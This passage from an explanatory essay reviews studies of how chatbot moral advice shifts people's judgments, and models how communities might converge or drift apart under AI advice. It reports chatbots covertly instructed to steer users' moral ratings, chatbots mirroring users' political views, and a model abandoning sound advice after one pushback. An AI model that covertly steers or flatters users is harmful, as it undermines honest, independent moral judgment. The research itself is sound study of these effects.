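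The analysis covered only the 767 people who correctly said who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had planned this exclusion, but it probably removed many people who had barely read the advice, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. Participants judged the dilemma only once, after seeing the advice, so the experiment could not show whether anyone gave up a view they already held or how long any change lasted.

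ChatGPT's advice has also changed since then. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more concerned with the total good and less with individual rights. Consistent advice pushes all users in the same direction, rather than some one way and some the other as inconsistent advice does.

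### Do the arguments matter?

ChatGPT's arguments don't seem to explain these results. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people followed advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, even when they thought a human advisor had written it. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

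In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used choices closer to ordinary life than the runaway trolley problem. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first of their three studies, 189 British adults read advice that GPT-4o had written. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Participants who believed the advice came from a philosopher with a doctorate rated this advisor as more reliable than the chatbot, but the advice moved them no further. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries also generally trusted human advisors more but still shifted their judgments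 towards the AI's advice.

A chatbot's track record also made little difference to its influence. In the second study, 490 people tried a chatbot that researchers had set up to give either useful advice or nonsense. The nonsensical version told one participant, who had complained about teammates doing too little work, to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated this version far lower, yet when it later gave them sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma, it changed their answers about as much as the useful version did.

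The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with only a summary of the dilemma. Across those two groups, answers became 8.4 points more selfish, though the average answer still favoured the altruistic option. When the chatbot gave an absurd reason, warning that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, the advice backfired and answers became about 7 points more altruistic.

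Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough. In Haidt's scheme, a verdict that persuades people equally well with or without reasons looks more like social persuasion, which needs no argument, than reasoned persuasion. This is surprising because people have no friendship with an experimental chatbot to protect. The finding also suggests that a plausible verdict might sway Ruth as much as a good argument about Tom would.

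The absurd reasons were so obviously bad that the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice a subtly bad argument. Landes and colleagues also measured answers only minutes after the advice, and they think the effects may be fairly short-lived.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested whether chatbots can cause a lasting change in people's moral views. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which concern duties and rules such as not harming people. The other argued from utilitarian principles, under which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

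The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with the chatbot before judging it again, and each person exchanged about 49 messages in total. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas a third time, again without a chatbot.

Someone who approves of a harmful act more often might care more about saving lives or less about the rule against harm, and counting approvals would not show which. Lyu and colleagues separated the two with process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013.

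The method compares two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better overall result, so duty and consequences conflict. For example, a person might have to torture a suspect to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. In the other ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, such as torturing the suspect to find a bomb that contains only paint, so the act is wrong by both principles. A person who cares about consequences will treat the two kinds differently, while a person who only follows the rule against harm will reject the act in both.

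Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 90% of the cases where the principles agree and 60% of the cases where they conflict. The calculation has two steps:

1. The utilitarian inclination, *U*, is the difference between the two rates: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.
2. The deontological inclination, *D*, is how often the person rejects harm when consequences are not deciding the answer: 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

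*U* and *D* can therefore rise or fall separately. The method fails if *U* equals 1, because the second step would then divide by zero, so the researchers had to drop one participant.

The table shows the average scores after conversion to a common scale, on which 1 point is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
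| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the conversations, the gap between the groups was *d* = 0.90 for deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 for utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. For deontological inclination, this means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the deontological chatbot would have the stronger inclination about 74% of the time just after the conversations and 65% of the time two weeks later.

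These effects are large for one session and far larger than those in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots. Study 1 had no group without a chatbot, but this matters less than in the sycophancy experiments because practice with the dilemmas would have affected both groups alike. It therefore can't explain why they moved in different directions.

Lyu and colleagues argue that people had internalized the principles and were not just going along with the chatbot. That may be true, but the last test reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test. The researchers also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer, because only the deontological shift faded significantly. But the two scores fell by 0.16 and 0.23, and the difference between those declines is too small to support much of a conclusion.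 We also don't know whether the effect faded because people forgot the arguments or because they talked to someone who disagreed.

### From dilemmas to policies

A change in how people answer dilemmas would matter more if it also affected their views on public questions. In their second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to use one of the two chatbots or to judge the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 policies, imagining that their local government was considering them. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists.

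Both chatbots again strengthened the inclinations they argued for, this time relative to a group that used no chatbot (*d* = 0.77 for the deontological one and 0.67 for the utilitarian one). Lyu and colleagues estimated that the stronger deontological inclination lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 new policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect was on abortion rights, where agreement fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

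Oddly, the same change lowered support for both gun restrictions and torture. The researchers' explanation is that people with a stronger sense of duty worry more about taking part in a wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. People who judge by consequences can still disagree about what a policy will lead to, which might explain why the utilitarian chatbot moved them in no consistent direction.

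The policy results are weaker evidence than the results on dilemmas. They estimate an indirect effect, the part of a chatbot's influence that comes from changing a person's moral inclination. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but could not randomly assign the inclinations, so the estimates would be misleading if something else about the conversations affected both the inclinations and the policy ratings. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so nobody knows whether these effects lasted.

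### Five-minute conversations in Hong Kong

People in Lyu's experiments spent a whole session on moral argument, while *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of five minutes per case. The study recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

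For four of the acts, participants then discussed the case with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to steer them towards leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and towards strictness if they had rated it below 5. After rating each of the other four acts, they made small talk with a second chatbot about subjects such as cats and dogs.

| Condition | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
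|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, by about 1.3 points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency, and still differed from the starting ratings two weeks later. The averages moved slightly further over those weeks, but by amounts that chance could easily produce, so they don't clearly support Teng and colleagues' claim that the effects strengthened. Ratings in the lenient condition fell a further 0.17 points, the same amount as in the small-talk condition.

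The design also makes the chatbot's effect hard to isolate, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. The researchers found no such drift during the five-minute conversations, but over the following two weeks, high ratings in the small-talk condition fell noticeably without any chatbot arguing for leniency. Some of the leniency at two weeks would therefore probably have appeared anyway. Thinking about a case for five minutes may also make people more moderate, and a chat about cats doesn't control for that. Lyu's experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning the direction in which each chatbot pushed.

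Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Overall, these ratings shifted modestly just after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. However, people steered towards strictness wanted significantly more punishment at the two-week follow-up, though not immediately after the conversation. Those steered towards leniency showed no significant change at any point. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, not punishment. If people can come to see an act as less wrong without wanting to punish it less, a change of moral view may have limited effects on how they treat others.

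With 53 participants, each serving as their own comparison, the study could detect a large effect but not measure its size precisely. The result for strictness rests on only 26 students and other young adults. The researchers also chose acts that people tend to find moderately wrong, which left judgments plenty of room to shift. The study supports the claim that a short conversation can change a judgment, but it doesn't show how far a typical person would move or whether strictness is easier to induce than leniency.

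Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that nobody noticed the steering. That inference is weak, because people can notice that someone is arguing for a position and still like them. The similar ratings do suggest that the persuasion caused little irritation, unlike a rebuke from a friend.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

A person can also act on advice without changing their moral views. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

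The figure is less striking because 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. Some people may simply like to report that they took advice. Even among those who called their problem very severe, though, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the overall rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%. Religious believers were more likely than others to follow the advice, and Zheng and colleagues found that they also ask for it more often.

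Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit from following the advice. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who followed advice about personal problems reported feeling better, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Well-being is a poor measure of moral advice, though. If a chatbot told Ruth to apologize to Tom, the apology could be right even if it made her miserable for a month.

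This trial is closer to everyday use than the experiments on moral persuasion, since nobody told the chatbot which moral view to promote. It measured what people said they had done and how they felt, but not their moral views. Ruth might write to Tom because a chatbot suggested it and still believe she had done nothing wrong. But Tom might reply and tell her why he had stayed away.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

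The large and lasting shifts in moral judgment all come from experiments in which chatbots had instructions to argue for one side. These experiments show what chatbots can do if a company, a government or a user decides to use them that way, but their effect sizes don't measure how much an ordinary chatbot would change the views of someone like Ruth.

Ordinary use might well have weaker effects, because chatbots often give no verdict or side with the user. People also seem harder to persuade about situations they have lived through, as the smaller effects in Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggest.

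People may consult the same chatbot for years, but no experiment has lasted nearly that long. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from tailoring its replies to each person. But the study examined closeness, reliance and the sharing of personal information, so its results don't show whether anyone's moral views changed.

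The direction of any influence is as uncertain as its size, because it depends on whether a chatbot mostly applies its own default values or affirms what its users already think.

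## Does everyone get the same moral advice from AI?

Chatbots can make people's moral views more alike only if they give many people similar advice. Ruth and the many other users asking about a quarrel with a relative might get different advice because one model varies its answers, because companies' models differ, or because a chatbot adapts to the person asking. Models seem to draw on a narrower set of values than people do, but they often disagree with one another in their verdicts, and one sentence about the user can change the advice.

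### Agreement on verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Each model had to blame the post's author, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the post left out too much to tell. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of verdicts match perfectly, 0 when they match no more often than by chance, and negative when they systematically disagree.

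The larger models mostly gave the same verdicts when they judged the same posts again. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.37 for Llama 2, a small open model. Two people who pasted the same story into Claude Haiku would usually get the same verdict, but in real life they would write different stories, as Ruth and Tom surely would about the house.

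Different models agreed much less. The best-matched pair, Claude Haiku and Google's PaLM 2, had an agreement score of 0.33, while Claude Haiku and Mistral scored −0.64. In one post, a woman refuses to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety and is afraid to ask shop staff for it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the woman, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared her, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly for its range of verdicts. On most posts, three to five of the seven models agreed.

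Users can hear mostly the same verdicts even when alpha is low. Claude Haiku cleared the author in 86.9% of posts and PaLM 2 in 88.1%, so both must have cleared the same author in at least 75% of them. Alpha is low because it discounts chance agreement, and two models that clear nearly everyone would often agree by chance. That agreement still counts when the question is whether people hear the same advice. The most extreme disagreement came from two small models with unusual verdicts. Llama 2 blamed the author in 79.2% of posts, and Mistral blamed both parties or neither in about 75%.

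Companies have since replaced all seven models, but newer ones still differ widely in leniency, as Gemini and Qwen did in the comparison described earlier.

### Similar wording

Other researchers have concluded that models are strikingly alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored pairs of replies by how close their lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

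Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two replies to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of randomly chosen replies, which score close to zero because they usually answer different requests and have no topic in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the rest amounts to a hivemind, because nobody had measured how alike people's own replies would be. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river.

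The two studies measured different things, and both results can be true because models can write similar text and still disagree about who was wrong. Two replies to Ruth might both discuss grief, boundaries and honest communication, while one advises her to write to Tom and the other tells her that she owes him nothing. A measure of similarity in meaning could rate these replies as close, but a count of verdicts would record a disagreement. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, the models' explanations shared more words with one another than with the Reddit comments, even though the models often gave different verdicts. Requiring models to choose one of five labels may also exaggerate small differences in how they assess a case.

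If that pattern holds for moral advice in general, users of different chatbots might come to weigh the same considerations but still reach different conclusions.

### Models compared with the range of human opinion

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with the spread of human opinion. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with about 32 human judgments for each. They had GPT-4o-mini retell every dilemma in neutral terms, to make it harder for a model to recognise the post or side with its author. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict and a reason each time. Because of the neutral wording, the results concern the models' default values more than their sycophancy.

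The researchers measured the absolute difference between the share of people who approved of an act and the share of runs in which the model approved. If 60% of people approve and the model approves in 95% of its runs, the difference is 35 percentage points. A person would then hear disapproval from 40% of randomly chosen members of the public, but in 5% of the model's runs.

OpenAI's models came closest to people's verdicts, with an average gap of 25 points, compared with 28 for Anthropic's. The gap fell to 22 when Russo and colleagues pooled verdicts from all ten models, which suggests that models with different leanings partly balance one another. Models matched people well where people agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool.

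If people split 55 to 45 on a question, a priest who always gives the same answer will have a gap of at least 45 points. This is not a fault in a single adviser, and it matters little while the next parish has a different priest, but it matters more when a single model advises millions of people.

The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. A classifier extracted 3,783 expressions of value from both sets of reasons. The researchers used software to help group these into 60 values, and five people checked the groups. The table shows how often some of these values appeared, as a share of all the values mentioned.

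| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Each group's ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the top ten values were the same for models and people, but the models repeated the most common ones and rarely used the rest. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, attribute this kind of narrowing partly to training models to predict the most likely next words, which favours common views over rare ones. Their review also found that models instructed to speak for a particular group tend to capture the group's average opinion and miss the disagreement within it.

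The comparison probably makes models look somewhat narrower than individual human advisers. Dozens of strangers together will mention more values than one person would, and Ruth would normally ask one friend rather than 32. The people were also English-speaking Reddit users. An earlier version of the study, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), lists the models, most of which date from 2024.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better advice, either. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate moral reasoning in AI, distinguishes whether a model reflects people's values from whether it applies moral principles correctly. A model could reproduce the exact split of opinion on Reddit and still reason badly about Ruth's case.

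### How often models mention religion

Models seldom bring up religion as a source of moral guidance. A consortium led by Brigham Young University (BYU), which also includes Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, released three studies of AI and religion in May 2026. One of them, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), introduced the AllFaith benchmark, which has 150 questions on topics like grief, forgiveness and marriage. The questions, such as whether it is okay for friends to lie to each other, do not mention religion.

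The researchers put the questions to 27 models, and an AI judge gave credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious leader or a religious practice, including prayer or meditation. On average, about 8% of answers earned credit.

They also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect the answer to each question to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results by topic. People expected religion in 59% of answers about grief and loss, but it appeared in 16% of the models' answers. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for personal ethics.

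These figures overstate the gap for moral questions in general. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. The researchers also asked people what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may not be what they want from a chatbot. The scoring looks strict in at least one case. The researchers present one GPT-5.4 answer as an example with no religious content, although it advised a user who regretted many mistakes to consider talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor".

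A companion study tested what models advise people who are thinking of changing their religion. According to BYU, nearly every model leaned towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses. xAI's Grok had the strongest biases, and models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest. Different companies' models pushed users in the same direction, which would favour convergence more than silence about religion does.

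### What changes when a user mentions a faith

A chatbot can give a believer advice that fits their faith without mentioning religion, so *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) scored the advice itself. It has 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one, each with guidance based on that tradition's respected texts. In every test, a user described a dilemma to one of five recent models and then pushed back once on the answer. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1, for advice against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion in that tradition would endorse.

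When the user did not mention a faith, the average score was 0.45 for Buddhist, Taoist and secular dilemmas but −0.03 for Catholic and Sunni Muslim ones. One line telling the model that the user was a practising believer raised the Catholic and Muslim average to 0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to 0.71. The models could evidently give advice that fitted these faiths, but they usually didn't unless they were told the user's faith.

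The one-line statement was less effective once the user argued. After the user pushed back once, the models partly backed down from about one in six first answers that had been right by the tradition's standards. With the full guide, the three best models conceded almost nothing.

Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and traced them to what they call a secular therapeutic default, which treats the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as something to relieve, and distance as a reasonable remedy for a strained relationship. For example, a user who had betrayed a close friend's trust wanted to feel forgiven without asking the friend for forgiveness. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to help at first, but after the user insisted, it answered that someone who had truly reckoned with what they did could move on without confessing, and called this "just landing the plane".

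This is close to Ruth's situation, since an adviser with the same outlook could easily help her feel at peace with a blocked number. It also fits the heavy emphasis on autonomy in Russo and colleagues' data. But the five models differed widely, with average scores when no faith was stated ranging from 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 5 to −0.42 for Qwen3.

No human scored the conversations, and one of the two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested. The researchers based their account of a therapeutic default on their own reading of transcripts, without a blind check. The scores also measure how well advice fits a tradition's texts, but many believers disagree with parts of their own tradition's texts.

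Communities with different doctrines may also want similar practical advice. Kadous and colleagues had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions, and the concrete advice was the same on 78% of them. However, one family of models wrote and compared all the answers, so some of that agreement may come from the models.

### Memory and personalization

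A chatbot with a memory can take account of who is asking without the user having to explain each time. The company stores facts about the user or summaries of past conversations and adds them to the text the model receives, so the model gets different input when two people type the same question.

Akbulut and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their five-day study of relationship advice. In the memory group, the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, the chatbot received a description of the person, drawn from a long questionnaire about their life and personality, that included phrases such as "likes mental challenges". A control group used a chatbot with no memory of previous days.

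Participants in the memory group (*d* = 0.67) and the survey group (*d* = 0.79) rated the chatbot as more personalized than the control group did. But after the first conversation, both groups were less inclined than the control group to follow its advice (*d* = 0.35 and 0.41). The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have made that group less inclined to follow its advice. By the last day, the gap in willingness to follow advice had narrowed considerably.

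The type of personalization also seemed to affect how comfortable people felt asking other people for advice. After five days, participants in the control and memory groups reported feeling less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. The survey group reported no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. This is one possible interpretation, and because every group used a chatbot, the study can't show how people's comfort would have changed without one.

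The study measured people's reactions, not whether the personalized chatbots gave different advice, so it doesn't show that memory makes moral advice more varied. *FaithfulBench* suggests that memory could, because one stored line about a user's religion would give the model the same information as the line in that experiment.

The advice would depend heavily on what the chatbot remembers. If it stores that Ruth is a practising Catholic, its advice may move closer to what her parish would tell her, which would help preserve differences between communities. If it stores eight months of complaints about Tom, its advice may move closer to what Ruth already thinks. That would also make advice more varied, but it would look more like sycophancy than pluralism and could contribute to drift.

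### Ways to make advice more varied

Russo and colleagues designed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling to bring models closer to the human range. It does not retrain the model, but changes the instructions it receives:

1. The researchers count how often people mention each of the 60 values, both overall and in dilemmas on a particular topic.
2. For each reply, a program randomly draws a short profile of values for that topic, with a weight for each. Values that people mention often are more likely to come up.
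3. The model judges the dilemma with that profile in its instructions.
4. The program repeats the draw for every reply, so that the replies together reflect a range of values.

The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11. The ten values that models used most made up 51.3% of the values they mentioned, down from 81.6%. A cruder version based on six broad moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement.

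With this method, two people with the same problem could get opposite advice because of a random draw. Users as a whole would hear something like the human range of opinion, but each would hear only one view and might not learn that others exist. The draws also come from Reddit users in general, so Ruth would not get advice that reflects the values of her own parish.

To avoid this, the researchers also merged several profiles into one reply that presents a range of reasonable views. They asked 100 people to compare such replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. People found the merged replies more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. Merged replies could also fail to change a user's mind. If Ruth reads three views and one excuses her, she may pick that one.

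Users can get more varied replies by changing how they ask. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made models' replies more diverse, although they did not test this on moral advice. Jiang and colleagues agree that such methods help, but argue that companies should also build variety into training so that users don't have to ask for it.

Companies could also state how their models should handle moral and religious differences. Anthropic's published constitution describes how Claude should behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for its models. Wingate and colleagues studied both documents and found almost no mention of religion. They infer that models' omission of religion is probably an unintended effect of training and safety policies, and they call for explicit rules.

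They acknowledge that such rules would have to avoid preaching to people who don't want it. They suggest, for example, that a chatbot could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, or mention clergy among the people worth talking to. For Ruth, that would mean a priest who has met Tom.

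## Do people who consult AI drift apart or converge?

A chatbot's advice to Ruth partly reflects the default values it brings to every user and partly reflects what Ruth already thinks. The default values should bring people's views closer together. The part that reflects a user's own views should leave those views where they are, free to drift apart from other people's. Simple arithmetic shows that both effects can occur at once, so that communities become more alike while the members of each become less alike.

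### A model of two communities

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how people influence one another. A number represents each person's view, and in every round each person adopts a weighted average of the views around them, giving more weight to the people they trust more. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as *p*(*t* + 1) = *Tp*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) lists everyone's views in round *t*. Each row of the table *T* lists the weights one person gives to everyone's views, and the weights in each row add up to 1.

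The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It applies DeGroot's idea of averaging to the earlier example of a village and a city, whose average ratings of how acceptable it is to cut off a sibling are 3 and 7 out of 10. In each round, everyone gets advice and moves halfway towards it. The advice can come from two sources:

- A community advises its own average.
- A chatbot advises a mix of the user's view and a default of 5. If *s* is the share that echoes the user, the advice is *s* × (the user's view) + (1 − *s*) × 5.

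When people consult their community, a villager at 4 hears the village average of 3 and moves to 3.5, while a villager at 2 moves to 2.5. The villagers grow closer to one another, but that average doesn't change, and the gap with the city stays at 4.

Suppose everyone consults the chatbot instead. If *s* = 0, the average villager hears 5 and moves to 4, the average city-dweller moves to 6, and the gap falls to 2 in one round. If *s* = 0.5, the villager hears 4 and moves to 3.5, the city-dweller moves to 6.5, and the gap falls to 3. If *s* = 1, each hears their own view and the gap stays at 4. In general, each round multiplies a user's distance from 5 by *k* = (1 + *s*)/2.

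People also change their minds for personal reasons, such as an illness or a family quarrel. Suppose that in each round everyone's view also shifts by a random amount that averages zero and has variance *v*. If the variance within a community is *W*, it becomes *k*²*W* + *v* in the next round and eventually settles at *v*/(1 − *k*²) when *k* is below 1. Community advice halves each member's distance from the community's average, so *k* is 0.5 and the variance settles at 1.33*v*. With a chatbot that has *s* = 0.5, *k* is 0.75 and the variance settles at 2.29*v*. With *s* = 1, advice no longer moves anyone toward the average, and the variance grows by *v* every round without limit.

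| Adviser | Gap after one round | Gap after five rounds | Variance within each community in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own community | 4 | 4 | 1.33*v* |
| Chatbot, *s* = 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.33*v* |
| Chatbot, *s* = 0.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.29*v* |
| Chatbot, *s* = 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.36 | 5.26*v* |
| Chatbot, *s* = 1 | 4 | 4 | No limit |

With *s* = 0.5, the village and the city eventually have the same average, but the variance within each is about 70% higher than when people consulted their own community.

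The total variance can stay almost the same while differences between communities disappear and differences within them grow. Suppose *v* = 1 and people switch from consulting their community to consulting a chatbot with *s* = 0.8. The total starts at 5.33, of which 4 comes from the difference between village and city. In the long run it is 5.26, all from differences within the two communities.

The model also implies that reducing sycophancy limits drift within a community but speeds up convergence on the chatbot's default. If a company reduced *s* from 0.8 to 0, people in the same community would hold views as close together as if they had consulted one another, but the gap between communities would halve in one round instead of about seven.

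A company could avoid the trade-off by giving different communities different defaults. A chatbot with *s* = 0 that used a default of 3 for villagers and 7 for city-dwellers would have the same effect as community advice. The *FaithfulBench* results suggest that telling a model the user's religion is a step in this direction, though the model would need information about the community's outlook, not just the user's.

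### Partial displacement and other complications

The model assumes full displacement: people who use the chatbot take no advice from anyone else. Most people still consult others, so suppose that a tenth of their advice comes from a chatbot with *s* = 0.5 and the rest from their community. The variance within each community then settles at 1.38*v*, slightly above the 1.33*v* with community advice alone. The gap between communities shrinks by only 2.5% a round, taking about 27 rounds to halve. In this model, even a small share of AI advice eventually makes communities converge, while people within each community drift only slightly further apart.

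That second result also depends on the assumption that a community's advice is the average of its members' views. But Ruth's parish also has a creed, which it teaches to new members whatever the current ones think. If each community's advice stayed fixed, at 3 in the village and 7 in the city, and a tenth of members' advice still came from the chatbot, the gap would shrink only to about 3.8. Communities with firm teachings could therefore keep most of their differences, as long as their members mostly consulted one another.

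The model also treats the village and the city as separate groups. In DeGroot's model, people connected by chains of trust all eventually reach the same view under fairly general conditions, even without AI. Real societies don't seem to work this way, since national averages moved apart on most World Values Survey questions. Models based on averaging probably overstate long-run agreement, because real people also ignore advice and choose whom to listen to. The illustration is useful for distinguishing the two effects, but not for predicting how fast either will happen.

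The default of 5 is another simplification. A real AI model's default may not lie midway between communities, and companies retrain their models on text that people may have written after consulting AI. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled this feedback. Their AI system combines its previous output with a weighted average of people's current views, and people then give some weight to its output. In one version, the population has a majority and a minority, and members of each listen mostly to their own group. If the training data overrepresent the majority, the majority's views gain extra influence over the final consensus.

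Acemoglu and colleagues found that when the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Local systems, trained on a particular community or topic, did reliably improve learning. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic. The researchers defined good learning as reaching the best estimate that everyone's information would allow, so their results apply more clearly to questions of fact than to questions like what Ruth owes Tom.

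No one seems to have measured *s* for moral advice, but it is probably well above zero. In *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had language models pose as users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas never stated their ideology, yet the chatbots moved towards their initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations, most strongly for extreme personas. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* adds that long conversations and stored details about the user can make a chatbot more likely to mirror the user's views. If moral advice follows the same pattern, *s* would be highest for heavy users and for people far from the default. The model's fixed *s* would then overstate how much these people move.

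### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether talking to an ordinary chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Unlike most sycophancy experiments, theirs included a comparison condition without a chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. The set came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick decisions that would favour a particular result.

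Eight of the 30 decisions involved moral or social trade-offs. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever participants sent, but the money had a 10% chance of being lost. In another, participants decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, knowing there was a 25% chance that a coin flip had decided the contest.

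Each decision had three stages:

1. Participants read the description and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot, or to talk to a more sycophantic one. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes.
3. Participants made their final choice, usually with real money at stake.

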